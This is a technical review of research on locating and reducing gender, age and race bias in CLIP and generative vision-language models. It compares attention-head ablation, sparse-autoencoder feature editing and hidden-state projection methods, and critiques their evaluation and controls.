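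Suppose CLIP classifies images of 100 male and 100 female doctors, and labels 40 of the men and 20 of the women as doctors and the rest as nurses. With the same totals but no gender difference, it would label 30 in each group as doctors and 70 as nurses. Comparing the actual counts with these gives χ² = 9.5 and V = √(9.5 / 200) = 0.22.

V does not measure whether predictions are correct. Calling every doctor a nurse would give a V of 0, so accuracy has to be reported with it. V also tends to be above 0 by chance in small samples, so Yasser and colleagues ran a significance test for each occupation and found significant gender differences in 19 of the 42. The comparison covers only male and female because the set has only 55 images of people whom FACET's annotators marked as non-binary.

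### What four heads changed

The search selected four heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, which is about 107 more images classified correctly. As a control, Yasser and colleagues ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381 on average (standard deviation 0.002), and accuracy averaged 64.16%.

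The overall V of 0.381 is hard to interpret. Yasser and colleagues say their search used the average V over the significant occupations, but 0.381 is too high to be that average. The five highest values were 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255, so the average over 19 occupations is at most 0.28. If 0.381 comes from pooling all the images, even a perfect classifier would score above 0, because the men and women in FACET have different occupations.

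The results for single occupations are clearer. The table shows what happened to the pictures of 180 male and 179 female doctors.

| Heads ablated | V | Men labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
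| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

With all four heads ablated, CLIP labelled 41 fewer female doctors as nurses and 29 more as doctors. L23H4, in the final layer, accounted for 87% of the drop in V. It also accounted for most of the effect for craftsmen, where accuracy on women rose from 31.6% to 41.1% and accuracy on men fell from 41.5% to 38.6%.

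The other heads' labels were a poor guide to their effects. L21H2 had the "woman" and "man" labels, but ablating it corrected the classification of only one female doctor. L22H14, whose top description in Gandelsman and colleagues' list was "A silver color", passed the thresholds even though it had almost no effect on doctors.

### Why the ablation is a diagnosis

Yasser and colleagues present the ablation as a way to confirm what the heads do, and they say explicitly that it is not a debiasing method. Accuracy rose for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, fell for 7 and didn't change for 1. It rose by 7.6 percentage points for doctors and fell by 5.4 for nurses.

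They attribute the drop in accuracy on nurses partly to CLIP having labelled female doctors as nurses before the ablation, which they say inflated nurse accuracy. This can't be right if accuracy is the share of nurse pictures that CLIP labels correctly, because pictures of doctors don't affect that figure. More likely, CLIP had associated a feminine appearance with "nurse", which helped it recognise female nurses but led it to mislabel female doctors. That would explain why ablating the heads lowered accuracy on nurses and raised it on female doctors.

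After the ablation, CLIP still labelled 55.3% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 36.7% of male doctors. Yasser and colleagues add that removing a head that favours one group can push predictions towards another, which may create a different bias.

Ablation also removes everything else the head contributes. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tested this on heads whose top five TextSpan descriptions all fitted one concept, according to three language models. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, switching these heads off reduced accuracy at recognising the country in a photograph from 26.41% to 16.38%, while switching off heads with incoherent descriptions reduced it only to 25.66%. The paper also found that the heads with coherent descriptions contribute to social bias. Removing the heads that are easiest to interpret, and so most tempting to edit, may therefore harm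 the model's other abilities.

Other researchers are more optimistic about editing heads. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* describes replacing the class-token outputs of demographic heads with fixed prototypes or zeros, and reports less gender and ethnicity bias without a loss of performance. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) studies whether a targeted intervention while the model runs can repair biased heads in language models. Editing only part of a head's output could leave more of the head intact, and sparse autoencoders offer even narrower targets for editing in CLIP.

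### Choosing thresholds on the test images

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds. For each, they ablated the selected heads and measured V and accuracy on the evaluation images. They then kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy. This is circular, because they chose the heads partly for the result they then reported.

They acknowledge the risk and give three replies. The first is that the search chose thresholds, while the similarities with text determined which heads could pass. This limits the search, which could not pick an arbitrary set of four heads, but the thresholds still determine which heads end up in the set.

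Their second reply is the random control, which shows that ablating four random late heads isn't enough. But it compares the best result of a search with the average of ten random sets. A fairer control would shuffle the similarity scores between heads, repeat the search and report its best result. Still, the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

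The third reply is that the TextSpan labels and the class-level results support the same conclusion. The labels are useful evidence because they don't depend on V. The class-level results aren't independent of the search, because they come from the same heads and images. The stable accuracy isn't independent either, because the search rejected any combination that lowered it.

Choosing the thresholds on half of the images and testing on the other half would have avoided most of this. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier done something similar with generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations, choosing heads on 25 occupations and testing on the other 152. It took pictures where the gender stereotype points to the wrong occupation, such as a female pilot whom CLIP might take for a flight attendant, and compared the heads that contributed most when CLIP answered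 wrongly with those that contributed most when it answered correctly.

Yeo and colleagues also found that L23H4 was the leading gender head in ViT-L/14, and they found a leading gender head in the final layer of a smaller and a larger CLIP model. The ViT-L/14 result supports Yasser and colleagues better than any of their three replies, although Yasser and colleagues write that no earlier work had tried to find the components responsible for demographic bias in such encoders.

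Their measure of bias was the average difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Average gender gap | Gap in the ten worst occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 54.7 |
| Ablate gender heads | 10.7 | 43.7 |
| Strengthen occupation heads | 10.3 | 24.8 |
| Both | 9.8 | 18.0 |
| Both, on random heads | 14.6 | 35.3 |

Yeo and colleagues strengthened occupation heads by asking GPT-4o for visual differences between two occupations, turning these into text directions and doubling the heads' components along them. This reduced the gap more than ablating gender did. The last column exaggerates all the improvements because it covers the ten occupations with the largest gaps before the edit. Almost any disturbance would tend to shrink such extreme gaps, and editing random heads also shrank them. The average gap is a better guide, and the random edit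 increased it.

Yeo and colleagues then ablated the same heads for an image search on FairFace, a set of face photographs. They searched for people matching words such as "evil" or "smart" and measured how far one gender dominated the top 1,000 results. For ViT-L/14, the score fell from 30.1 to 26.2, which corresponds to the dominant gender's share falling from about 68% to 65%. For the smaller ViT-B/16, the score fell from 31.3 to 16.8. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model, as does the bias itself. *Data Matters Most* reports that larger encoders had less gender skew among OpenAI's CLIP models but more among the open reimplementations.

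### The search largely failed for age

For age, the procedure selected L21H5, L22H4 and, again, L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.226. The largest age difference was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older ones. The ablation left the figure for older guards unchanged and increased V from 0.238 to 0.247. The data included only 29 older guards, so this test could easily miss a small improvement.

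L23H4 seems to carry more than gender. In Yeo and colleagues' study, its TextSpan descriptions include "A photo of a young person" and "Image with three people" as well as "A photo of a woman". Ablating the three age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015, nearly as much as ablating the four gender heads did, and Yasser and colleagues attribute most of this drop to L23H4.

They suggest that CLIP spreads age over more heads than gender, but they don't rule out that their ranking missed the right heads. There was also less bias to remove, since only 7 occupations had significant age differences. The texts may also describe age poorly. Those for the middle group included "Adult" and "Grown-up", which apply to nearly everyone in pictures of people at work.

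### When words miss what an image vector contains

A medical study shows how a reading method based on words can miss a bias that researchers know is in the data. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, took chest X-rays and trained a logistic regression on their image vectors to detect an enlarged heart. They then approximated the classifier's weights as a combination of word vectors:

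classifier weights ≈ c_1 × "wide" + c_2 × "globular" + c_3 × "male" + …

A large positive coefficient suggests that the classifier associates the word with the disease. Unlike TextSpan, which explains a single head, this method explains a trained classifier. Both methods depend on a match between image features and words.

Bertolini and colleagues first blurred or changed the brightness of the images in one class, so that the classifier could use the difference as a shortcut. With CLIP, the coefficients for "blurred" and "dark" responded as expected. With UniMedCLIP, a medical model, they responded to brightness but hardly to blur. The method could therefore find plainly visible biases, but not every time.

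Next, they increased the share of men among the diseased patients and reduced it among the healthy ones, in steps up to 25%. The coefficients for "male" and "female" barely changed, although the one for "male" should have risen and the one for "female" should have fallen. "Female" had the higher coefficient in both models.

One possible reason is that the classifiers didn't use sex. But the words "male" and "female" also corresponded poorly to sex in the images. When Bertolini and colleagues retrieved the X-rays that best represented each word, the results matched the patients' recorded sex badly. Both models also placed the images closer to "male" overall, and CLIP's attention maps for the two words looked almost the same. Bertolini and colleagues conclude that the image and text encoders probably represent sex differently.

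A near-zero coefficient for "male" is weak evidence that an image vector contains no information about sex. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) trained classifiers on the image vectors of several medical models related to CLIP, and the classifiers predicted the patient's sex better than chance for every model. Most of these models were different from Bertolini and colleagues', and predicting sex from an image vector doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on sex.

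The same caution applies to TextSpan, which can only choose among the descriptions in its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues' 72.77% shows that their descriptions cover most of what CLIP needs to classify ImageNet, but a feature could matter little there and still affect CLIP's predictions for older guards. If a head matches a gender word and ablating it changes the predictions, that is good evidence that the head carries gender, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. For age, Yasser and colleagues could rank the heads again using directions computed from FACET's age labels instead of text. If ablating the new candidates reduced the age differences, the problem would have been the words used in the original ranking.

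## Switching off gender features found by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows narrower edits than ablating a whole attention head, because it splits a vector into thousands of features that an engineer can switch off one at a time. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried this on CLIP, LLaVA and InternVL2 with a method called DeBiasLens, described in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. It made CLIP's image searches more gender-balanced in most of their tests. But in the smaller CLIP model's image encoder, switching off random features worked almost as well as switching off the gender features, so most of the improvement there must have another cause.

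### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

An SAE turns a vector v into a much longer list of activations a, most of them zero, and then uses the activations to rebuild v:

a = ReLU(W_enc (v − b₁))

v̂ = W_dec a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each activation multiplies its own decoder vector, so the reconstruction v̂ is a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus a constant. Training makes v̂ resemble v while keeping the activations small:

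loss = |v − v̂|² + λ Σ a_j

The second term pushes the SAE to represent each vector with few features. An and colleagues also limit it to 20 active features per vector.

In the nurse example from the first section, projecting out "female" reduced the "nurse" component of (3, 1) from 2.6 to 0.8. An SAE that has learned the "female" and "nurse" vectors can write (3, 1) as 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8). Switching off "female" then leaves (0.75, 1), which has a "nurse" component of 1.25. More of "nurse" survives than with projection because this removes only the part of the vector that the SAE assigned to "female". However, the training loss has no term for concepts, so the SAE may not learn separate features for the two.

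An and colleagues use a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its features into groups and is trained to rebuild the vector from the first group alone, then from the first two, and so on. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found in tests on language models that this type separated gender from profession better than other SAEs did.

DeBiasLens isn't training-free, because its SAE has to be trained. For a generative VLM with about 7 billion parameters, An and colleagues trained an SAE with 16.8 million parameters in 1.42 GPU-hours, compared with 0.32 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. The SAE's advantages are that researchers can inspect its features, reuse it for age or race, and adjust the strength of the edit after training.

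### How DeBiasLens chooses and removes features

DeBiasLens attaches an SAE to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder, or both. An and colleagues trained the image SAE on 86,744 photographs from FairFace and the text SAE on captions from Cocogender, a COCO-based dataset. They didn't use demographic labels for training.

DeBiasLens needs labels to choose the features. For each gender, it lists the features that are active in at least 90% of that group's examples and discards any that also reach 90% for the other gender. From the rest, it takes the feature with the highest average activation. This gives one "female" feature and one "male" feature, and it sets both to zero.

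The rule excludes features that respond to nearly every face, but it doesn't require a large difference between the groups. A feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would qualify as "female".

After decoding, DeBiasLens mixes the result with the original vector:

v′ = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

An and colleagues mix the two because an SAE trained on faces may shift every vector towards its training data. They set α to 0.6 in most tests. At α = 1, the image SAE reduced CLIP's accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, from 99.5% to 59.1%. At α = 0.6, accuracy was 97.5%.

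The edit therefore makes two changes at once. If r is the reconstruction with every feature left on, and only the "female" feature is active, with activation a_f and decoder vector d_f, then

v′ = v + α (r − v) − α a_f d_f

The last term removes the gender feature. The middle term adds part of the SAE's reconstruction error, even when no feature is switched off.

### Gender balance in image search

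An and colleagues gave CLIP text queries that don't mention gender and examined the 1,000 closest photographs from a FairFace test set with equal numbers of men and women. They measured the imbalance with Max Skew, which *SANER* (2024) defines as

Max Skew@k = max over groups g of log(p_g / (1/G))

where p_g is the share of group g among the top k results and G is the number of groups. If 700 of the 1,000 results show men, Max Skew is log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.336. An and colleagues multiply it by 100, which gives 33.6. With two groups, the score runs from 0 for equal numbers to 69.3 when all the results show one gender.

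Max Skew does not measure whether the photographs fit the query. In a balanced gallery, a model that picked photographs at random would score close to 0, so damage to the model can look like an improvement in fairness.

| Model and edit | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unedited | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| SAE on image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
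| SAE on text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| SAEs on both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), unedited | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| SAE on image encoder | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| SAE on text encoder | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| SAEs on both | 16.2 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |

On the smaller model, the text SAE lowered the score for occupations from 33.5 to 16.2. This corresponds to the larger group's share of the results falling from about 70% to 59%. For stereotype queries, the share fell from about 69% to 54%. (Bend-VLM, which adapts its edit to each query, reached 10.2 on occupations.)

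The method did not always help. The image SAE left the smaller model's score for activities almost unchanged, and the text SAE raised the larger model's score from 23.2 to 26.9. The text SAE worked better on the smaller model and the image SAE on the larger one. An and colleagues suggest that the larger model's higher image resolution explains this difference, but the models also differ in size, and two models are too few to identify the cause. Using both SAEs was always worse than using the better one alone, so an engineer would have to test each SAE separately.

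An and colleagues chose α = 0.6 after seeing how it affected performance and skew on FairFace, which may make these results look better than they should. For the text SAE, 0.6 gave the lowest skew of the values they tried. They also tested DeBiasLens on two other image sets, where the average score fell from 18.2 to 12.1, so the improvement isn't limited to FairFace.

### Answers from LLaVA and InternVL2

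*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had shown that editing SAE features in CLIP's image encoder can steer LLaVA's output. An and colleagues used the same approach to reduce gender bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B. They asked yes-or-no questions about the occupation, character and skills of people in 5,000 photographs, and measured the share of questions for which the models' "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women.

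At α = 0.6, this share fell from 0.62 to 0.50 for LLaVA and by 40 to 50% for InternVL2. LLaVA improved most on questions about gendered character traits, where the share fell from 0.75 to 0.54. It fell only from 0.35 to 0.325 on questions about occupations.

The next table shows general ability on MME, which has separate perception and reasoning scores, and on two other benchmarks, MMMU and SEED-Bench-2.

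| Model | α | MME perception | MME reasoning | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 1,205 | 235 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| | 0.6 | 1,188 | 266 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| | 1.0 | 931 | 222 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0 | 1,647 | 537 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| | 0.6 | 1,617 | 478 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| | 1.0 | 1,562 | 401 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

An and colleagues say the method preserves general performance. This is roughly true of LLaVA at α = 0.6, but InternVL2 lost 11% of its reasoning score, and the score fell with every increase in α. Setting InternVL2's gender features to negative values instead of zero was far worse, reducing the perception score to 524 even at α = 0.2.

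They also tested InternVL2 on SBBench, whose images don't contain enough information to settle the questions, so the right answer is an option such as "cannot be determined". With the gender features off and α = 1, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.9% on gender questions and from 43.1% to 48.5% on age questions. Switching off the age features instead produced the same two accuracies. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits affect several demographic attributes at once. But both edits also replace the original vector with a reconstruction, which could explain the whole improvement. If the reconstruction loses detail about the people in the image, for example, the model may answer "cannot be determined" more often.

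### Random features as a control

The best evidence on this point comes from the smaller CLIP model's image encoder. An and colleagues compared the Max Skew scores at α = 1 after switching off random features with the scores after switching off the features they had selected for gender, age and race.

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
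| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Switching off the age or race features reduced the corresponding skew far more than switching off random features did. Switching off the gender features reduced gender skew only slightly more than switching off random ones. At the usual α of 0.6, gender skew was 13.9 with the gender features off and 14.1 with random features off. The unedited score was 18.8 in one of the paper's tables and 21.9 in another, so the choice of gender features explains at most about 4% of the improvement. The rest presumably comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction.

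One likely reason is that the encoder spreads gender over many features, so removing two has little effect. A classifier predicted gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original image vectors and 95.2% from the edited ones. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) makes a related argument about CLIP's own coordinates and recommends removing a whole subspace instead of replacing individual coordinates.

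The selected features may also have little influence on the output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10 to 15% of neurons and SAE features in CLIP's image encoder could steer the model. Suppressing features worked best in the middle layers, but DeBiasLens edits the last layer.

The text encoder gave clearer results. Switching off its gender features lowered gender skew but had almost no effect on other attributes such as age. A general loss of information would probably have changed those attributes too, so the text SAE's large improvements more likely come from switching off the gender features.

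Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* that switching off features and decoding can increase bias. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for about 37 million images and chose gender features with a linear probe. Setting these features to zero raised Max Skew from 0.294 to 0.574 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as hair colour. A better way of choosing features lowered Max Skew to 0.263, but hair colour classification for the worst-served group then fell almost to chance, from an AUC of 0.755 to 0.528.

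Bărbălau and colleagues got better results by using the SAE only to find a gender direction, which they then projected out of the original vector. This avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. With an adjustment to protect accuracy, Max Skew was 0.261 and the AUC was 0.752. The SAE may therefore be more useful for locating gender information than for rebuilding the vector without it.

### Turning features down instead of off

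*SEM* (Sparse Embedding Modulation; Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps the decoding step but adjusts the features by degrees. It edits only CLIP's text vectors. Its SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on 8.5 million general captions, so it isn't specialised in people. Training took about 90 minutes on one GPU.

SEM gives each feature a content score, which is the share of 328 neutral sentences that activate the feature less than the query does. A feature that is more active for the query than for 312 of them scores 0.95. A bias score compares sentences such as "A portrait of a man." with the neutral sentences and with sentences about the other gender. SEM then combines the scores into a multiplier M, which is below 1 if the bias score is higher and above 1 if the content score is higher. The new activation is

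a′ = M a + (1 − M) a_neutral

where a_neutral is the feature's median activation for the neutral sentences. If a = 0.8, a_neutral = 0.1 and M = 0.25, the new activation is 0.275. A gender-related feature thus moves towards its usual level instead of to zero, and a feature that matters to the query becomes stronger.

Guimard and colleagues tested this on 100 professions, using texts such as "A photo of a female doctor." The edit raised the average cosine similarity between the male and female versions from 0.956 to 0.974, and their similarity to the original neutral text was 0.878. Projecting out gender gave 0.916 and 0.415 on the same two measures. This test favours SEM because SEM took the content scores from the neutral text, which projection did not use.

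SEM reduced gender skew in image search less than DeBiasLens did in its own tests. For stereotype queries on FairFace, Max Skew over the top 500 results fell from 0.346 to 0.277 on the smaller CLIP model and from 0.326 to 0.298 on the larger one. On UTKFace, another face dataset, Max Skew rose from 0.185 to 0.201 on the larger model.

SEM better preserved what the user asked for. In searches for a hair colour on CelebA, the share of correct results rose from 62.9% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 62.2% to 69.8% on the larger one, although gender skew hardly changed. When Guimard and colleagues removed the boost for relevant features, the smaller model's skew on CelebA stereotype queries dropped from 0.495 to 0.334, but its share of correct results in the hair colour searches fell to 64.1%. The boost therefore makes results more accurate but also increases gender skew.

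A version of SEM that uses no information about gender also reduced the skew. It takes the median activations over several paraphrases of the query and turns down the features that seem irrelevant to the query. On the smaller model, this gave a Max Skew of 0.268 on FairFace, slightly better than the gender-aware version. On the larger model, taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP vectors, with no SAE, gave 0.262, better than any version of SEM. Some of the skew must therefore come from the wording of the query, and taking the median over paraphrases can reduce it without training.

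### Gender or something correlated with it

A feature that is active mainly for women may represent long hair or make-up. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes gender in CelebA as a combination of simpler cues, including beards, hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) individually altered SAE features for beards, glasses and blond hair, which changed the predictions of a CLIP-based gender classifier. Beards were strongly associated with "male", glasses moderately, and blond hair with "female".

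An and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained an SAE on CelebA, where a "female" feature also responded to hairstyle. They preferred FairFace partly for this reason. Its images are cropped around the face, which removes most clothing and background, but hair, beards and make-up remain.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, asked whether such features respond more to images or to text. They ran pairs of images and captions through CLIP and computed, for each feature, the average of

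|image activation| / (|image activation| + |text activation|)

If a feature has an activation of 0.6 for an image and 0.2 for its caption, the pair scores 0.75. Features more than one standard deviation above the mean counted as image-dominant, and those more than one standard deviation below it counted as text-dominant.

Yan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder on CLIP to remove all image-dominant features from pictures of people and all text-dominant features from descriptions of people. Removing the image-dominant features reduced gender classification accuracy by 17.65% for women and 5.64% for men. Removing the text-dominant features reduced it by 7.27% for women and 28.67% for men. They conclude that CLIP represents femininity mainly through visual features and masculinity more through text.

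This is weak evidence about gender features, because Yan and colleagues did not select the features for their relation to gender. The removal may also have made the classifier favour one answer. If it labelled more of the edited pictures "male", accuracy would fall more for women even if the removed features had nothing to do with femininity. Removing random features as a control would help here too. In an earlier test on COCO images, removing 426 image-dominant coordinates from CLIP's vectors reduced classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, and removing 426 random ones reduced it to 75.7%.

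Yan and colleagues also ordered seven pictures of women by the share of each picture's most active features that were image-dominant. The pictures with the highest shares showed details such as a backless skirt and hair accessories, and those in the middle showed women at work, including a politician and a doctor. Seven pictures are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that some apparent gender features represent stereotypically feminine clothing and styling.

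Researchers often check a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. These can reveal an obvious mixture, as with the hairstyle, but if nearly all of them show women with long hair, it's unclear whether the feature represents women or long hair. Measuring the feature on men with long hair and women with short hair would be more informative. Researchers can also change one cue at a time, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues did with the colour of a hat or scrubs, and record the feature's activation.

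Even these tests may not isolate a pure gender feature, because a photograph shows gender only through cues like these. For an image search engine, it may be more useful to check whether people can still search for the cues after the edit. The hair colour searches in SEM test this, but none of Imagenette's ten classes describes people, so DeBiasLens could make CLIP worse at finding "a person with long hair" without lowering its Imagenette score.

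## Suppressing mentions of gender, race and age in generated text

A VLM that describes a photograph often mentions the person's gender, race or age, whether or not the user needs it. In *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) tried to suppress these mentions in LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision by projecting a direction out of the models' hidden states. Their main method, PAR, reduced mentions of race in every test. When they targeted gender, their two ways of counting mentions gave opposite results in half of the tests, and LLaVA also named people's occupations less often. Even where mentions clearly fell, the experiments don't show that the models treated people more equally.

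### How PAR finds and removes a direction

Protected Attribute Removal (PAR) looks for a direction that is present when the model is about to name an attribute. Banning a list of words would be simpler, but it would also block words such as "black" and "white" when they describe clothes.

To find the gender direction, Ratzlaff and colleagues generated 256 pictures of people and paired each with the question "What is the gender of the person in the image". For comparison, they took 256 ordinary image-prompt pairs from LLaVA's instruction data, leaving out any that mentioned the attribute. They recorded the hidden states at layer 18 for both sets, subtracted the averages and scaled the result to unit length:

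a = average state for gender questions − average state for ordinary inputs

They then projected this one direction out of the hidden states at every layer of the language model, each time it produced a token.

PAR's direction runs from ordinary inputs to questions about gender, whereas Marin-Llobet and colleagues' directions ran from "male" to "female". Suppose that gender questions give an average state of (4, 1) for pictures of women and (4, −1) for pictures of men, and that ordinary inputs give (1, 0). If the pictures show men and women equally often, the average for gender questions is (4, 0), and a is (1, 0) after scaling. Removing a turns (4, 1) into (0, 1) and (4, −1) into (0, −1), so the model can still tell the women from the men. PAR could therefore stop a model from mentioning gender without removing its information about gender.

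The two sets of inputs also differ in other ways. One has short questions about generated pictures of people, and the other has varied instructions about ordinary photographs. The direction probably includes some of these differences, so removing it could affect the style of a response as well as its references to gender.

### PARzero and its gradient step

PARzero computes a new direction for each image and needs no example set, only a list of words to suppress:

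1. Run the model on the image with a prompt about the attribute, and record the hidden state h at layer 18.
2. Change the image tokens slightly so that the listed words, such as "man" and "woman", become more likely.
3. Run the model on the changed tokens, record the new state, and subtract the old one to get the direction.
4. Answer the user's prompt while projecting this direction out at every layer.

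The second step uses a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of the image tokens on a chosen quantity. Here the quantity is a loss:

L = Σ (z_i − z̄_i)²

where z contains the model's scores for all vocabulary entries, and z̄ is a copy in which the listed words have been raised by the highest score in z. If "woman" scores 5 and the highest score is 10, its target is 15. (The paper's formula raises all the other words instead, but its text and diagram both describe raising the listed ones.) PARzero moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the listed words more likely. If raising the first coordinate of a token (2, 1) helps "woman" and raising the second hurts it, a step of 0.1 gives (2.1, 0.9).

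PARzero uses gradients, as training does, but it is training-free in the usual sense because it doesn't use them to update the model's weights. It treats the weights as constants and changes only the features of one image, only to find a direction. The next image therefore starts with the same model.

PARzero still needs more computation and more access to the model than an ordinary projection. The software must trace the effect of each image feature through the language model to the word scores, then run the model again on the changed features. Ratzlaff and colleagues call PARzero their most efficient option because it needs no preparation. For a large collection of images, PAR may take less computation, since it computes its direction only once.

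### Counting mentions in 1.8 million responses

Ratzlaff and colleagues generated 1,820,904 responses to images from SocialCounterfactuals, FACET and DA-COCO, a set of COCO photographs with labels for perceived gender and skin tone. They used five prompts, one each for a detailed description, a story, a character's backstory, a self-description written as if by the person shown, and five keywords about the person.

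They compared PAR and PARzero with the unedited models and with two prompting methods. One, reprompting, asks the model to rewrite its answer without bias. The other, explanation, first asks it to identify any bias in the answer.

Mentions were counted in two ways. The first method finds pairs of adjacent words in which the first word is on a list. Annotators checked the most frequent pairs so that "black woman" could be counted as a mention of race and "black coat" excluded. In the second method, GPT-4o lists and counts every explicit reference to the attribute. The table gives mentions per 1,000 responses before and after PAR.

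| Model and images | Gender, word pairs | Gender, GPT-4o | Race, word pairs | Race, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, SocialCounterfactuals | 358 → 483 | 1,103 → 842 | 790 → 549 | 235 → 46 |
| LLaVA, FACET | 439 → 282 | 1,095 → 949 | 635 → 543 | 21 → 1 |
| LLaVA, DA-COCO | 617 → 537 | 2,689 → 2,269 | 374 → 274 | 82 → 17 |
| Llama, SocialCounterfactuals | 233 → 130 | 1,641 → 1,564 | 1,480 → 629 | 437 → 194 |
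| Llama, FACET | 329 → 120 | 2,169 → 2,800 | 2,537 → 635 | 136 → 24 |
| Llama, DA-COCO | 607 → 329 | 3,396 → 3,589 | 1,824 → 456 | 202 → 69 |

For gender, the two counts moved in opposite directions in three of the six rows. On SocialCounterfactuals, LLaVA's mentions of gender rose by 35% by the word-pair count but fell by 24% by GPT-4o's count. On FACET, Llama's mentions fell by 64% by the word-pair count but rose by 29% by GPT-4o's.

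Ratzlaff and colleagues don't explain these disagreements, but a change in phrasing could be one cause. If the annotators accepted "woman wearing" but never reviewed "woman who", replacing the second phrase with the first would raise the word-pair count without adding a mention. GPT-4o can recognise more phrasings, and it found about 2.5 to 7 times as many gender mentions in the unedited text, so its count is probably more accurate. However, its instructions on gender list adjectives and nouns but not pronouns, so it is unclear whether a text that uses "she" throughout should count.

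Neither count gives the share of responses that mention gender. Llama's 3,396 mentions per 1,000 responses could come from three or four in every response, or from many in some and none in others. The counts also don't adjust for length, so shorter responses alone could lower them.

### Race gives clearer results

Mentions of race fell in all six rows, by 14 to 75% according to the word pairs and by 56 to 95% according to GPT-4o. The group's earlier study, *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (2024), had found similar reductions with a direction built from synthetic SocialCounterfactuals images. On COCO photographs, this direction reduced LLaVA-1.5's mentions of race by 65% according to word pairs and 57% according to GPT-4o. A third estimate, which used human labels to correct the automatic counts, was 62%, with a margin of error of 29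 points. The agreement is good evidence that the edit reduces mentions of race and that a direction found in synthetic images can work on real ones.

The size of the effect is less certain. In Llama's unedited responses to FACET images, counting word pairs gave 2,537 mentions of race per 1,000 responses, while GPT-4o counted 136. If GPT-4o was roughly right, about 95% of the word pairs did not refer to race. PAR reduced the word-pair count by 1,902 but the GPT-4o count by only 112. Many of the lost phrases may therefore have described the colour of clothes or objects, and Ratzlaff and colleagues had chosen not to ban words in order to avoid losing such phrases.

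PAR worked better on some attributes than on others. According to GPT-4o, LLaVA's mentions of age on SocialCounterfactuals fell from 771 to 365, but Llama's rose slightly, from 869 to 893. The word pairs also showed a small rise for Llama.

PARzero had much weaker effects than PAR. On LLaVA, the word-pair counts changed by at most 5%, and the GPT-4o counts rose in five of nine tests. It did better on Llama, where the GPT-4o counts fell in eight of nine tests. For race on SocialCounterfactuals, the count fell from 437 to 329, compared with 194 under PAR.

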